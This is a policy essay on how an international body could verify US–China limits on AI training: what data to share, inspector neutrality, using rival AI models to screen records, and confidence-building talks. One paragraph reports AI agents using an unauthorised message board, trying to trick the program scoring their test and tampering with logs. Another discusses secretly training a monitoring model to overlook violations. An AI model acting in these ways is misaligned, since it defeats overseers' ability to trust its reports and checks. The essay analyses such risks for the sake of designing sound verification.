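Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Most proposed treaties would limit compute. If a company will not publish how many operations a training run used, a monitoring body could not share that figure with every member either. It could report only whether the run stayed below the limit.

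One way to divide the data would be:

| Data | Who could have them | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, public records, total number of chips in each country | All members | Rivals can already estimate most of this |
| Hashes of declared work, number of checks made and failed | All members | They do not reveal the work itself |
| Location of each chip, power use hour by hour | The body's staff | They would help an attacker choose targets and show how fast a developer is working |
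| Model weights, code, users' requests | Only the computers in the sealed room | They are a developer's most valuable secrets |
| Questions that test for dangerous abilities | A few testers | They may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer could train a model to pass |

The body could give every member a copy of the hashes, the short codes that show whether anyone has altered a record, on the day it received them. Neither its staff nor the host could then replace one unnoticed. Members could not read the underlying work, but they could confirm that the body had checked the same records the host first submitted. The number and timing of the hashes would still show when a data centre is busy, but the body could hide this by sending them in batches of fixed size.

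Chip locations are the hardest case, because a register of them could raise the same fear of attack that the IAEA's reports raised in Iran. The body could publish only national totals and send inspectors to sites picked at random from a sealed list. Rivals would then have to trust that the list was complete.

METR's right to dispute redactions would be worth copying. A state could withhold an item for a stated reason, and the inspectors could publicly report that they had needed it. Other governments still could not tell who was right, but a state that repeatedly withheld the same kind of item would find it harder to claim an innocent reason.

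### Who could be neutral

Many of the people who best understand the largest models work for a few companies, most of them in the two countries that would be monitoring each other. Pay is the first obstacle to hiring them. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service drives away expertise, and they would not impose one on an AI monitoring body.

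Governments could afford to pay inspectors more. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about half the minimum that Anthropic alone expects to spend on AI safety each year. The harder problem is that an inspector who had seen a rival's methods could sell that knowledge by changing jobs. A long ban on later work for developers would protect the host, but many good candidates would refuse those terms.

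Ownership and business ties also matter. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But it pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, directly, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business. An international body would need at least that rule. It should also refuse experts on loan from companies or governments, since such loans helped ruin the UN commission in Iraq.

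The United States and China would be less suspicious of experts from third countries, but few countries with many AI researchers are neutral between the two. Recruiting from the international network of government AI safety institutes would not reassure China, because the members Belfield lists are the United States, its allies and partners such as Singapore.

Argentina and Brazil didn't need to find neutral inspectors because inspectors from each country check the other's plants. An AI monitoring body could similarly send an American, a Chinese and a third-country inspector to every check, and require all three to sign the record. The American or Chinese inspector could then block a result by refusing to sign, so the body would have to publish the disagreement and each inspector's reasons.

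The designers could also rely on fewer scarce experts. Electricians and network technicians can check cables, count chips and read power meters, and every country has them at far lower cost. If the comparison happens inside the sealed room, the inspectors learn few secrets and their nationality matters less. Testing what a model can do would still need specialists, so a body could begin with limits on hardware and test models later.

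### Findings from a rival's AI

A body monitoring large data centres would collect far more records than its staff could read, so they would want AI to search them. The best models for this would probably come from the companies under inspection. Borovia would suspect that an Ardenian model had been trained to exaggerate Borovian violations or overlook Ardenian ones, and inspecting the model's weights would not reliably reveal such training.

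Even an honest supplier could provide AI agents that misbehave. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt, they tried to trick the program that scored their test, and some tried to tamper with logs. Governments would be right to doubt a monitoring system that gave such agents access to its records, whichever country had built them.

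One solution is to have AI flag possible violations and leave the judgment to people. Each rival would supply a model, both models would search the same records in the sealed room, and people would investigate a warning from either. If each model misses one violation in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. In practice they would miss more, because developers train on similar data and the models would share some mistakes. If Borovia secretly trained its model to ignore Borovian violations, Ardenia's model would still catch nine in ten of them. This arrangement would also produce more false alarms, since Ardenia could train its model to flag Borovia too often.

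The people called in should rely on checks simple enough for both sides to repeat. Ordinary software can recompute a sample and compare the hashes, and either government can read that software line by line. At the CTBTO, analysts review a machine-learning program's findings, and members can run their own software on the recordings. Members of an AI monitoring body could run their own software only on the data it shared with everyone.

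### Measurements or verdicts

The CTBTO can leave judgements to governments because each government can redo the analysis. If the important AI data never left a sealed room, members could not judge it for themselves, so a body that declined to reach conclusions would tell them almost nothing.

The IAEA has lost some trust over its conclusions and its Board's votes, but an AI body could hardly avoid reaching conclusions too. It could limit the loss of trust by answering only questions fixed in the treaty, such as whether a declared run stayed below the limit, and by answering only "yes", "no" or "unable to tell". Governments would decide how to respond.

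This arrangement would not suit a question such as whether a model is dangerous, because two honest laboratories can disagree about the answer and each government would favour its own laboratory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors in some older regimes did not have to make such a judgement and only had to establish whether a banned substance was present. The body could instead publish agreed test scores, with the range of results from several laboratories.

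When the body answers "unable to tell", it needs to state how much computation could have gone unmeasured. Suppose the meters at Borovia's site with 100,000 chips fail for 40 hours. Even at their theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could do no more than 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, this is 1.4 per cent of one forbidden run, and the body could tell its members that the gap hardly matters. Under a limit of 10²⁴, the same gap could hide 14 forbidden runs. The treaty could therefore set how long a gap may last at each size of site before inspectors must visit.

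### Talks without verification

Some analysts would leave verification aside for now. War on the Rocks (2026) recommends judging the current talks between the United States and China as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and improve communication between rivals. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea.

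Voluntary measures are easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023. Maritime safety talks between China and the United States stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Such channels may close when they are most needed, and neither side can check what the other reports. The case for them is that a phone call during a crisis is better than silence. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, quotes a Chinese scholar's warning that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a mistake that a call might clear up.

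The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of American government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

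Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. After they met in Washington that September, both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts: the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version calls it AI. This difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty would need shared terms for a training run or a violation. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House also did not define an incident.

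Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell an officer who weighs an AI system's advice from one who approves everything it suggests.

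American and Chinese public positions on limits leave little room for a monitoring body. At the summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said AI needed watching. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's statements are warmer. Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He repeated the point about human control in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

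But neither government's account of these meetings includes a proposal to limit training or to check compliance with a limit. War on the Rocks notes that the September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, and the published results from Shenzhen add none. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Technical work before a treaty

Of the possible next steps, joint technical work comes closest to what both sides want. The scholar quoted in *AI Safety in China* calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggests exchanges on how to evaluate safety, scenario exercises and shared terms. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a similar proposal.

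The Group of Scientific Experts, Daley's model for such work, practised mainly on earthquakes, which implicated nobody. Engineers could run an equally harmless exercise for AI by renting a small data centre in a third country, fitting it with taps, meters and a sealed room, and training a model whose code and data are already public. American and Chinese teams would take turns as operator and inspector, and the operators would try to hide an extra training run. Both teams would then publish how often the inspectors missed it and what secrets the instruments leaked.

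Such an exercise needs neither a treaty nor access to anyone's best model. It would give engineers in both countries experience with the same equipment, and shared experience of this kind later helped Soviet and American seismologists. If universities or standing institutes ran it, its findings would remain useful even if the two governments fell out, whereas talks between officials, such as the Geneva dialogue, may leave little behind when the officials change.

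Engineers who learn how a monitor fails also learn how to evade it, and each side could take that knowledge home. Exchanging the questions used to test for dangerous abilities would be riskier still, so the first exercises should avoid them. Governments might also use the work as an excuse to postpone harder decisions. War on the Rocks similarly warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Publishing a date for the first results would make stalling easier to see.

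Seismologists could start without any political decision about testing, but AI engineers may not have that freedom. American export rules could stop them from sending the chips, and Chinese officials might bar the leading companies' staff from taking part. If the two governments blocked even an exercise with a public model, they would be very unlikely to admit inspectors to a data centre holding a secret one.
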